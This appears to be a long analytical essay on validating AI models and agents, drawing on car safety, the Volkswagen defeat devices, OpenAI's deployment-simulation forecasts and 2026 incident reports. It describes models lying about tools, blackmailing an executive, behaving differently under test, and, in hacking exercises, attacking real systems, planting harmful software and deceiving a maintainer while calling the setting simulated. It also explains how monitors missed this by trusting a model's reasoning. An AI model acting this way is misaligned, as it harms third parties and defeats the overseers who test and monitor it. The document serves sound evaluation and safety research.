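A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows the kind of case they have in mind. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the crash as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over, and the car dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise had presumably tested both emergency braking and pulling over after a crash, but the harm came from doing one after the other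 with a person under the car.

The usual reply is that monitoring in service will find what the list missed. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* explains that the UN rules require manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences. Manufacturers must also record safety-relevant data in the car. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded. Because an update reaches every car, one crash can improve the whole fleet in a way that it doesn't improve human drivers.

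The reply is partly sound, but someone had to be badly hurt first. It also depends on companies reporting honestly. California suspended Cruise's permits after accusing it of withholding video footage of the dragging, and NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for omitting the dragging from its crash reports.

Monitoring can also miss a problem in a familiar situation. A stopped school bus is an obvious scenario for any American city, yet in late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases since the start of the school year in which Waymo cars had illegally passed one. Cameras on the buses revealed the cases, and at least five happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo then issued a recall. Outsiders were in a better position than the company to see the cars' mistakes.

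It would be better to learn from near misses than from injuries. In October 2026 the Commission presented research, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, on indicators such as the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision. The research used recordings of human drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance indicator separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883 (guessing would give 0.5), which makes it useful for choosing which recordings to examine. But the data came from people, and a gap that is dangerous for a distracted driver may be harmless for a computer that reacts in a fraction of a second. An automated car may also be in a dangerous situation without showing any of these signs, as when the Cruise car was standing still just before it pulled over.

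GlobalAutoRegs reports that WP.29's experts have also set up a task force on exchanging scenario information. If one manufacturer shares what it learns from a crash, all the others can test their own systems against the same scenario.

Statisticians can estimate how often types missing from a list will occur. In 1953 I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next observation is of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose a manufacturer sorts 100,000 traffic conflicts into types and finds 20 types that occurred only once. About one in 5,000 further conflicts will be of a type it hasn't seen. The estimate doesn't show how dangerous the new types are, and it depends on how finely the manufacturer divides the conflicts.

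### The situations of an AI agent

Engineers roughly agree on how to classify driving situations. They describe each one by the road, the weather, and the positions and speeds of everyone nearby, so an authority can read the description and ask why it includes no cyclists. No such description exists for the bank's agent, whose situation includes the wording of the instruction, the contents of thousands of files, the tools it can use and everything it has done since the job began.

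The estimate from Good's method depends heavily on how the developer sorts situations into kinds. Suppose the bank has records of 10,000 clean-up jobs. If the developer sorts them by type of disk, there may be five kinds, each common, and the estimated chance that the next job is of a new kind is zero. If it sorts them by the exact wording of the instruction, nearly every job is the only one of its kind, and the estimate is close to 100%. Both calculations are correct, so a claim such as "our tests cover 95% of situations" has no definite meaning until the developer can defend one way of sorting, for example by showing that the agent behaves alike in jobs of the same kind.

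Car makers are beginning to face a milder form of this problem. In some newer cars, a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing a path. Japan told WP.29's experts in October 2026 that such systems are hard to inspect and that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce. Engineers can still list the traffic situations, but they have less reason to assume that the car will respond similarly to two situations they see as alike.

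A developer can make its task easier by narrowing the agent's domain, as the shuttle's manufacturer does by keeping to a few streets. The bank could allow the agent only on certain servers, with a fixed set of commands, for jobs that employees pick from a menu instead of typing freely. The developer can then list the combinations and report which ones it tested. It could ask the bank's engineers, or preferably people with no stake in the result, to name cases it has missed, as SAE proposed for authorities.

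The limits have to be enforced. The UN rules require a car that can't continue safely, and has no driver to take over, to bring itself to a safe state, usually by stopping. An agent that meets a file system it doesn't recognise could similarly stop and ask. But a car can compare its speed and position with fixed limits, while an agent may not notice that a job has become unusual. Separate software should therefore enforce whatever limits a program can check, such as which server the agent is on. This works for a narrow agent, but a general-purpose assistant that accepts any instruction has no boundary to enforce. Its developer would have to argue from broad samples of real use, which would leave uncertainty about rare cases.

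Monitoring in service is in some ways easier for agents than for cars. The developer can keep a complete record of every command, and can detect a near miss, such as a blocked attempt to delete the backups, without a sensor. The bank would have to let someone read those records, though, and they may contain customers' data. An agent can also do damage in seconds, on every server where the bank has installed it, before anyone reads the first report. The bank would therefore do better to release the agent on one server at a time.

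## Simulated deployments of language models compared with real use

Waymo's road record couldn't confirm its simulations because the two measured different things. A chatbot's developer can make a fairer comparison if it writes down, before release, how often it expects the model to misbehave. Millions of people use a new model soon after its release, so the developer can check the forecast within weeks.

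*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026 by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, compares simulated deployments of the company's models with real use. Their method, deployment simulation, gives an unreleased model the openings of real past conversations to predict how it will behave after release.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

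1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers freeze the instructions for a set of graders, which are language models that each look for one kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies a grader flags is the forecast.
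5. After the release, the same graders read real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as harassment or encouraging a user to depend emotionally on the chatbot. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT use and may not hold elsewhere.

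They compared the simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting. One was Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The other was to assume that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and real rates across 60 forecasts (20 for each of three new models). The median error was a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would be either 15 or about 7.

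The simulation was also good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In the categories that Challenging Prompts covers, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so for 7.

Part of that gap comes from the extremism category. No model failed any of the Challenging Prompts on extremism, so the test predicted no change three times, and the researchers counted all three predictions as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation is right in 9 out of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7 out of 10. The simulation still does better, but there are very few cases, and the researchers made most of these forecasts after the models were already in use.

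The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the best test, because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes. The table shows six of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
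| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The rate tripled, which a developer assuming no change would have missed. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

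Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation predicted rates no better than assuming that the rates would not change. In the published data for GPT-5.4, the correlation was 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change assumption. Both are high because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any sensible forecast would reproduce that difference. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both methods, but the largest error was a factor of 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the no-change assumption.

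Williams and colleagues reply that the changes matter most. The simulation came closer than the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. But this way of dividing the behaviours favours the simulation, since the no-change assumption is bound to be wrong about rates that changed a lot, and a developer doesn't know before a release which those will be. The result still supports using the simulation to warn of large changes, if the developer expects some false alarms and misses.

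### The amended preregistration

The researchers preregistered the GPT-5.4 study, which means they filed their forecasts and scoring method in advance so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the outcome. They scored each forecast by

−[K·log p + (N − K)·log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies and K is the number with the misbehaviour. A forecast that makes the real count look surprising gets a high score, which is bad. Common behaviours affect the average most. Against the no-change assumption, the simulation lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking than it gained on lying about tools.

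The researchers tested whether a difference in average scores could be due to chance by flipping the signs of the differences for the individual behaviours in every possible combination. The p-value is the share of combinations that favour the simulation at least as much as the observed result does. A p-value below 0.05 is conventionally considered significant.

| Version of the forecasts | p-value against "nothing changes" | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
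|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release, before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April forecasts came from a more realistic simulation. Changing the forecasts then was defensible because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. But GPT-5.4 had already been in use for weeks, so the April forecasts couldn't have informed the decision to release it. The March forecasts could have, but they weren't significantly better than either alternative.

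The team then found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. One had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse. Williams and colleagues corrected both mistakes and warn that readers shouldn't treat the final 0.047 as confirmatory. To their credit, they also published all three sets of results, so readers can see how much the result depended on two clerical errors. The simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts now needs a new test.

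### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. To separate these causes, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied again to openings from its own real conversations. With the result of this replay, they could split the error in two:

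forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay) × (replay / real rate)

The forecast and the replay use the same model and simulated environment, so only their conversations differ. The replay and the real rate come from the same model and the same kind of conversation, so any difference beyond chance comes from the environment. Suppose the forecast is 10, the replay gives 20 and the real rate is 16. The forecast's conversations halved the estimate, while the simulated environment raised it by a quarter. These errors partly cancelled, leaving the forecast too low by a factor of 1.6.

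For GPT-5.4, the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real one, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was in their software, which didn't generate replies the same way as the system that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this. Calculator hacking also requires a browser tool, so a poor copy of the tools could easily distort this behaviour.

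This helps developers, because they can improve a simulated environment but can't control what users will ask. They can also measure the environment's error before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 for such a replay. However, the replay tests the environment only with the current model. If the new model uses a tool in a way the current one never did, a fault in the simulated tool may not show up until after the release.

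A developer can also correct for a bias that carries over from one model to the next, as with the bank's sandbox. The simulation of GPT-5.2 gave a harassment rate of 37.6, but the real rate was 56.0, about 1.5 times higher. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the same factor gives 54, which is much closer to the real rate of 63.4. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compares one simulation with another for this reason.

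In real use, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions while they were in use. Williams and colleagues conclude that sampling only the most recent conversations would probably improve the forecasts.

### Whether the model can tell

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will look too good. The researchers therefore took three measures of evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability or tendency to tell that it is being tested. They used GPT-5.2 and compared real conversations, simulated conversations and six groups of older tests.

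| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Older tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions that someone is testing its conduct | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in tests of conduct, none in tests of ability |
| The reasoning considers how someone will grade or oversee the reply ("metagaming") | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

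The older tests were often recognizable as tests from their format, for instance because they read like exam questions. The simulated conversations began with real people's messages and had few signs of being tests.

These figures are strong evidence that the simulation removes the obvious clues, but GPT-5.2 was replying to its own past conversations. A new model would see earlier replies that it didn't write and might detect the difference. The percentages are also averages over mostly harmless chats, so they would hardly change if a model were suspicious only in the few conversations where misbehaviour would be serious. Two of the three measures count only what the model writes in its reasoning.

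### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat takes little more than the text of the conversation, but an agent's next action may depend on files, programs and websites that have changed since the original job. Letting an unreleased agent act on the real ones would be dangerous.

Williams and colleagues tried to solve this for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, using about 120,000 jobs that OpenAI's own employees had given it. When the agent ran a command, another language model made up the response. To make these responses realistic, the researchers gave that model four aids:

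- the record of the original job;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it could run commands;
- a database of real tool responses from other jobs;
- read-only access to network services.

A third language model, the discriminator, then compared a real run with a simulated run that began the same way and picked the one it judged to be real. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which the discriminator picked the real run 52.5% of the time.

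A simulation can pass this test and still predict badly. Suppose the bank's tools fail in 5% of clean-up jobs, and the agent deletes the wrong files in a fifth of the jobs where they fail and in none of the others. It then deletes the wrong files in 1% of real jobs. If the simulated tools fail in only 1% of jobs, the predicted rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the real rate. Yet if the runs are otherwise identical, even a perfect discriminator would pick the real run from a pair only 52% of the time, because most pairs contain no tool failure. These figures are invented, but Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

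A wrong date in every simulated file might let the discriminator identify the simulation every time without affecting what the agent does. A score near 50% may only mean that the discriminator isn't very good. Both it and the simulator were based on GPT-5.4, so they may overlook the same flaws.

Comparing simulated and real rates of misbehaviour is a better check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex jobs, OpenAI found that the two rates were "just about" within the margin of error, which supports the simulation for that model. OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5's use inside the company, but no later measurements to compare them with.

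### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside auditors can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The people in those conversations had free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to publication. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

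Individual predictions can miss by more than those averages. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, studied five OpenAI models and found that 95% of WildChat predictions were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. An auditor who forecasts 10 cases per 100,000 should therefore allow for between 1 and 110. The errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours that they associate with agents, such as lying about tools. This isn't surprising, because two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages and few involve any tools.

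Auditors also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviours slightly, from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for replies that present uncertain information as certain, since the doubt may appear only in the reasoning.

Even rough forecasts may be more useful to an auditor than to OpenAI. OpenAI knows the previous model's real rates and can assume they won't change, but an auditor doesn't have those rates. Without access to real rates, an auditor also can't check a WildChat forecast unless the developer helps. If developers published real rates after each release, outsiders could measure the errors in their own forecasts and compare them with the errors from assuming that rates don't change.

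Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judging the replies. For the 11 models covered by both, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with one from Petri, a tool made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic that tests models in invented high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll warn that both methods may simply be measuring general quality, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got almost the same ranking from a second judge, but OpenAI made that one too.

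### Forecasts since the study

OpenAI now uses the method routinely. In April 2026, it called the method "experimental" and said some estimates had significant biases. By July, it was using the simulation to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health. OpenAI called these the only statistically significant changes, but it used a lenient threshold of 0.1 and didn't correct for testing many categories at once. At that threshold, an average of one in ten categories would appear significant by chance even if none had changed.

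The July system card should also have shown how the GPT-5.5 forecasts had turned out. But OpenAI had since changed its simulation too much to make a fair comparison, and it promised to prioritize such checks. Keeping a frozen copy of the old system, as the NRC expects of reactor companies, might have made the comparison possible. As of early December 2026, no other developer appears to have published a similar comparison of forecasts with real use. The evidence that the method can predict a new model's behaviour therefore comes mostly from one company and one blinded test.

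### Failures the method can miss

Deployment simulation can find only misbehaviour common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages, and recommends using the method alongside tests that search for rare, severe failures.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. It found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations, so Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. They assumed that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. Their main support for this is that the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but calculator hacking was fairly common.

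New abilities are harder to cover, because people ask a model only for what they think it can do. If the bank's employees have never trusted an agent with a whole server, no sample of their past conversations will include that job. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how the conversation would continue. Simulating several turns brought no clear improvement in early experiments with chats, but this may not hold for long jobs.

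The comparison also can't reveal errors that the graders make in both settings. If a grader misses half of all lies in both the simulation and real use, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though the true rate is twice as high. People have to check samples of the grader's verdicts to find such errors.

That check is harder for deception, because a grader often needs to read the model's reasoning to recognise it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the card, Astra is also less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning. Other tests also found Astra better behaved, so at least part of the improvement is probably real, but the flag counts alone can't show how much. A grader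 that checks only actions, such as whether a file still exists, doesn't depend on the reasoning, but it can't distinguish a deliberate deletion from an accidental one.

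## Systems that behave differently when tested

Validation in medicine, nuclear power and driving assumes that a product behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. That assumption holds for a titanium rib plate, which bends by the same amount either way. It may not hold for a language model, and it has already failed for diesel cars, which run much simpler software.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

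Regulators used to measure a new car's exhaust only in a laboratory. In the test, the driven wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The schedule is public, so laboratories can repeat one another's tests and manufacturers know what they have to meet. But the test is also easy to recognise, because the wheels turn for twenty minutes or more while the steering wheel hardly moves.

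The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected diesel cars sold in America to be clean enough to serve as an example for Europe, and asked West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three of them on the road. The engineers used portable equipment fitted to the cars and published their results in 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars had passed the laboratory test on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the high readings were probably not caused by faulty equipment.

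Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator still measured high emissions afterwards. In September 2015, with approval of its next diesel models at stake, the company admitted that its software could recognise the official test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software did this using steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

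American law had long banned defeat devices, which weaken a vehicle's emission controls outside of testing, but the official test couldn't detect them. A vehicle with one would have passed no matter how many times a regulator repeated the test.

A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under additional conditions that drivers normally meet. The European Union added a road test, which it had begun work on before the scandal because diesel cars from many manufacturers were dirtier on the road than in the laboratory. New models have had to pass it since September 2017. The test lasts 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic, with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust. At first, the EU let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because manufacturers needed time to adapt and partly because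 portable equipment is less exact. Regulators kept the laboratory test, and accepted less precise measurements on the road in exchange for a test that a car can't easily distinguish from normal driving.

Behaviour that changes under test is harder to rule out in an AI agent than in a car. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the rule for recognising a test, and security researchers found it in the engine-control software in 2017. A language model may learn such a rule in training without anyone writing it, and no one can reliably find it by inspecting the model. A road test is also safe enough to run before a car is approved, whereas testing an agent on a bank's only backups could destroy them.

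### Detecting a test, saying so, and acting on it

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes evaluation awareness as models recognising an evaluation and changing their behaviour as a result. This combines things that can occur separately, since a model may detect a test without saying so or acting differently because of it. Volkswagen's cars detected the test and acted on it without leaving any message that they had done so. A language model can also mention that it may be in a test but behave exactly as it would have anyway.

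Detection is the easiest to measure, because researchers can ask models to tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Both models and people did better on agent tasks than on chats.

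*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures, from eight models put through 100 simulated hacking exercises. The exercises were designed to test alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified that purpose 45% of the time. Counting only what a model writes unprompted can therefore greatly understate what it can work out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. In OpenAI's replayed chats, by contrast, models rarely took the conversation for a test.

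It is harder to establish that suspicion changes behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional company's emails and an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This gap doesn't prove that suspicion prevented the blackmail, because a model that is already likely to refuse may also be more likely to write that the story looks staged. To find the cause, researchers have to change the clues that the situation is a test and see whether the behaviour changes.

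### A test setting that models struggled to recognise

One response is to make the test harder to detect, as the EU did for cars. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried this for tests of whether a model would sabotage safety research while working as a programming assistant inside an AI company. A second model simulates the user and the tools' responses. To make the setting convincing, the researchers copied the tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and the way it manages long sessions.

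They then checked the simulated setting against real use. They took records of AISI staff working with Claude Code, summarised the jobs, and had models do the same jobs in the simulated setting. They showed each model a real record and a simulated one and asked which was more likely to come from a test. Most of the models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

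Because the jobs were the same, this comparison tests only the setting. When the researchers used the sabotage tests, the models could still tell them from real use, often because the jobs were unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as an implausible tool response, from suspicion caused by the task.

They argue that suspicion caused by the task isn't always a problem. If an order to wipe a server makes the bank's agent suspicious in the sandbox, the same order should make it suspicious at the bank, so the sandbox result still applies. The argument is a good one for tasks that employees actually give the agent. It doesn't help with dangerous tasks that nobody has yet given an agent in real use, because the developer can't know whether the real version would seem as suspicious to the agent.

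Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged some runs, but people checked a sample and found only false alarms. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs referred to a possible test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For the Opus 4.5 preview, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. These references weaken the evidence of good behaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that a model might commit sabotage only when confident of escaping detection.

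The method can also hide some of a model's awareness that it is being tested. When the model voices suspicion, the model playing the user can rewind the conversation and try again. In the last attempt, the tested model may have believed the scenario, or it may have doubted it without saying so. The researchers expect this effect to be small for current models, and they report results for all attempts as well as for the last one.

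### Real systems mistaken for simulations

In the summer of 2026, AI developers had to explain the opposite mistake, in which models reached real systems but wrote that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers four incidents with seven runs in total. All were hacking exercises in which the model had to find a hidden flag. The model was told there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The safeguards that normally block hacking were off, as is usual in such tests.

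| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, then entered a company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised a real company | At first, part of a replica of the internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
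| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system after trying and failing to abandon the task | Part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, it regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed. To check how Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence, Anthropic showed each tool response to a fresh copy of the model without the rest of the incident record. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system, whereas during the incident the model had clearly made that judgment for only 1% of its actions.

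Mythos 5 could therefore recognise a real system, but rarely did when that would have meant giving up. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. The model's answers also depended on who seemed likely to read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when told the answer was a private note.

Anthropic also looked for unspoken doubts with tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions for which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools' output indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can invent explanations.

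The company did not find a definite cause. One plausible contributing factor is that many training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure whether its setting is real may lean towards assuming it is simulated. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that the setting was simulated. It was correct about the setting, but such episodes may teach a model a habit that is dangerous in real settings.

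### Changing the evidence

Anthropic then tested whether the models would have behaved differently if the evidence had been clearer. The researchers went back to a chosen point in the record, edited what the model had seen, and let it continue many times so they could compare its behaviour with and without the edit.

In 89% of its answers to direct questions, Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the company was real, and in 75% it said that it had permission to attack. The researchers tried one edit that made the company look more real and two that made it clearer that the model lacked permission.

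| Edit to the record | Engaged the company's system at all | Went beyond reading information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 changed its behaviour in response to signs of missing authorisation, but not in response to a sign of realism. Realism might still affect the model in other situations. Here it already believed that the company was real, so more evidence of that could hardly change its behaviour. With this model, a developer might learn more by changing one sentence about permission than by spending a month making a fake company more lifelike.

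Mythos 5 responded differently. When it was about to commit to its plan, evidence that the system was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from 11% to 88%. Yet it went outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without that evidence. Only a blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

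A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. Anthropic suspects that a model tends to continue a course of action because it has already started it. A short sandbox test that gives the rules and immediately tempts the model to break them would miss this effect.

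Realism did affect the internal research model's behaviour. When researchers resumed its run from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when they inserted a statement that the company was real into its reasoning.

These experiments are a more direct way to find out what changes a model's behaviour than asking the model. But most of them start from the record of a run that had already gone wrong or was about to. They measure whether a model changes course from there, which may be very different from how often it would reach that point.

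### Why Anthropic distrusts its own rates

To study the behaviour from the beginning, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The figure was 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Severely harmful actions included creating a false identity, deceiving a person, planting harmful software and breaking into another party's system.

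In every harmful run, Mythos 5 expressed some belief that the setting was fake. In 76% of these runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but thought the people it met were bots or actors.

This time the models were right that they were in a simulation, which makes the result hard to interpret. If a message from a "stranger" reads as though a language model wrote it, a model may reasonably conclude that there is no stranger to deceive. Or it may be accepting any excuse to finish an impossible task. Mythos 5 had explained away real evidence in the original incident, so Anthropic suspects that biased reasoning contributed in the simulation too, but it didn't repeat the detailed analysis to check.

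Anthropic gives two further reasons to be cautious about the percentages. First, another language model ran the scenario as an automated auditor and tried to provoke misbehaviour, so a fixed environment would probably produce lower rates. Second, nobody knows how often real use combines an impossible task with unclear permission, so the percentages can't be converted into a rate for real jobs.

Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions, because an error in the grader should affect both sides. That is usually reasonable, but it fails if the grader's errors differ between models. One of Anthropic's monitors, which looks for dangerous behaviour in stored records, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A grader that accepts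 such reasoning will make the models that produce it look safer.

### AISI's incident and the real maintainer

In UK AISI's July 2026 incident, the institute had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' safeguards were off. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of hacking exercises by several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

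In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed. In its first report, AISI could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real.

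In October, Järviniemi and colleagues investigated this in AISI's follow-up. They returned to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and replaced the record with a summary, as agents' software routinely does during long jobs. To the summary they added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model then continued in a simulation without internet access. Separately, the researchers asked the model about the situation.

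After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules. Yet even with all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. As with Opus 4.7, a prohibition was far more effective at preventing the attack than evidence that the target was real. But a ban that fails this often isn't much of a safeguard, and with so few runs the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

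Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where they answered, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

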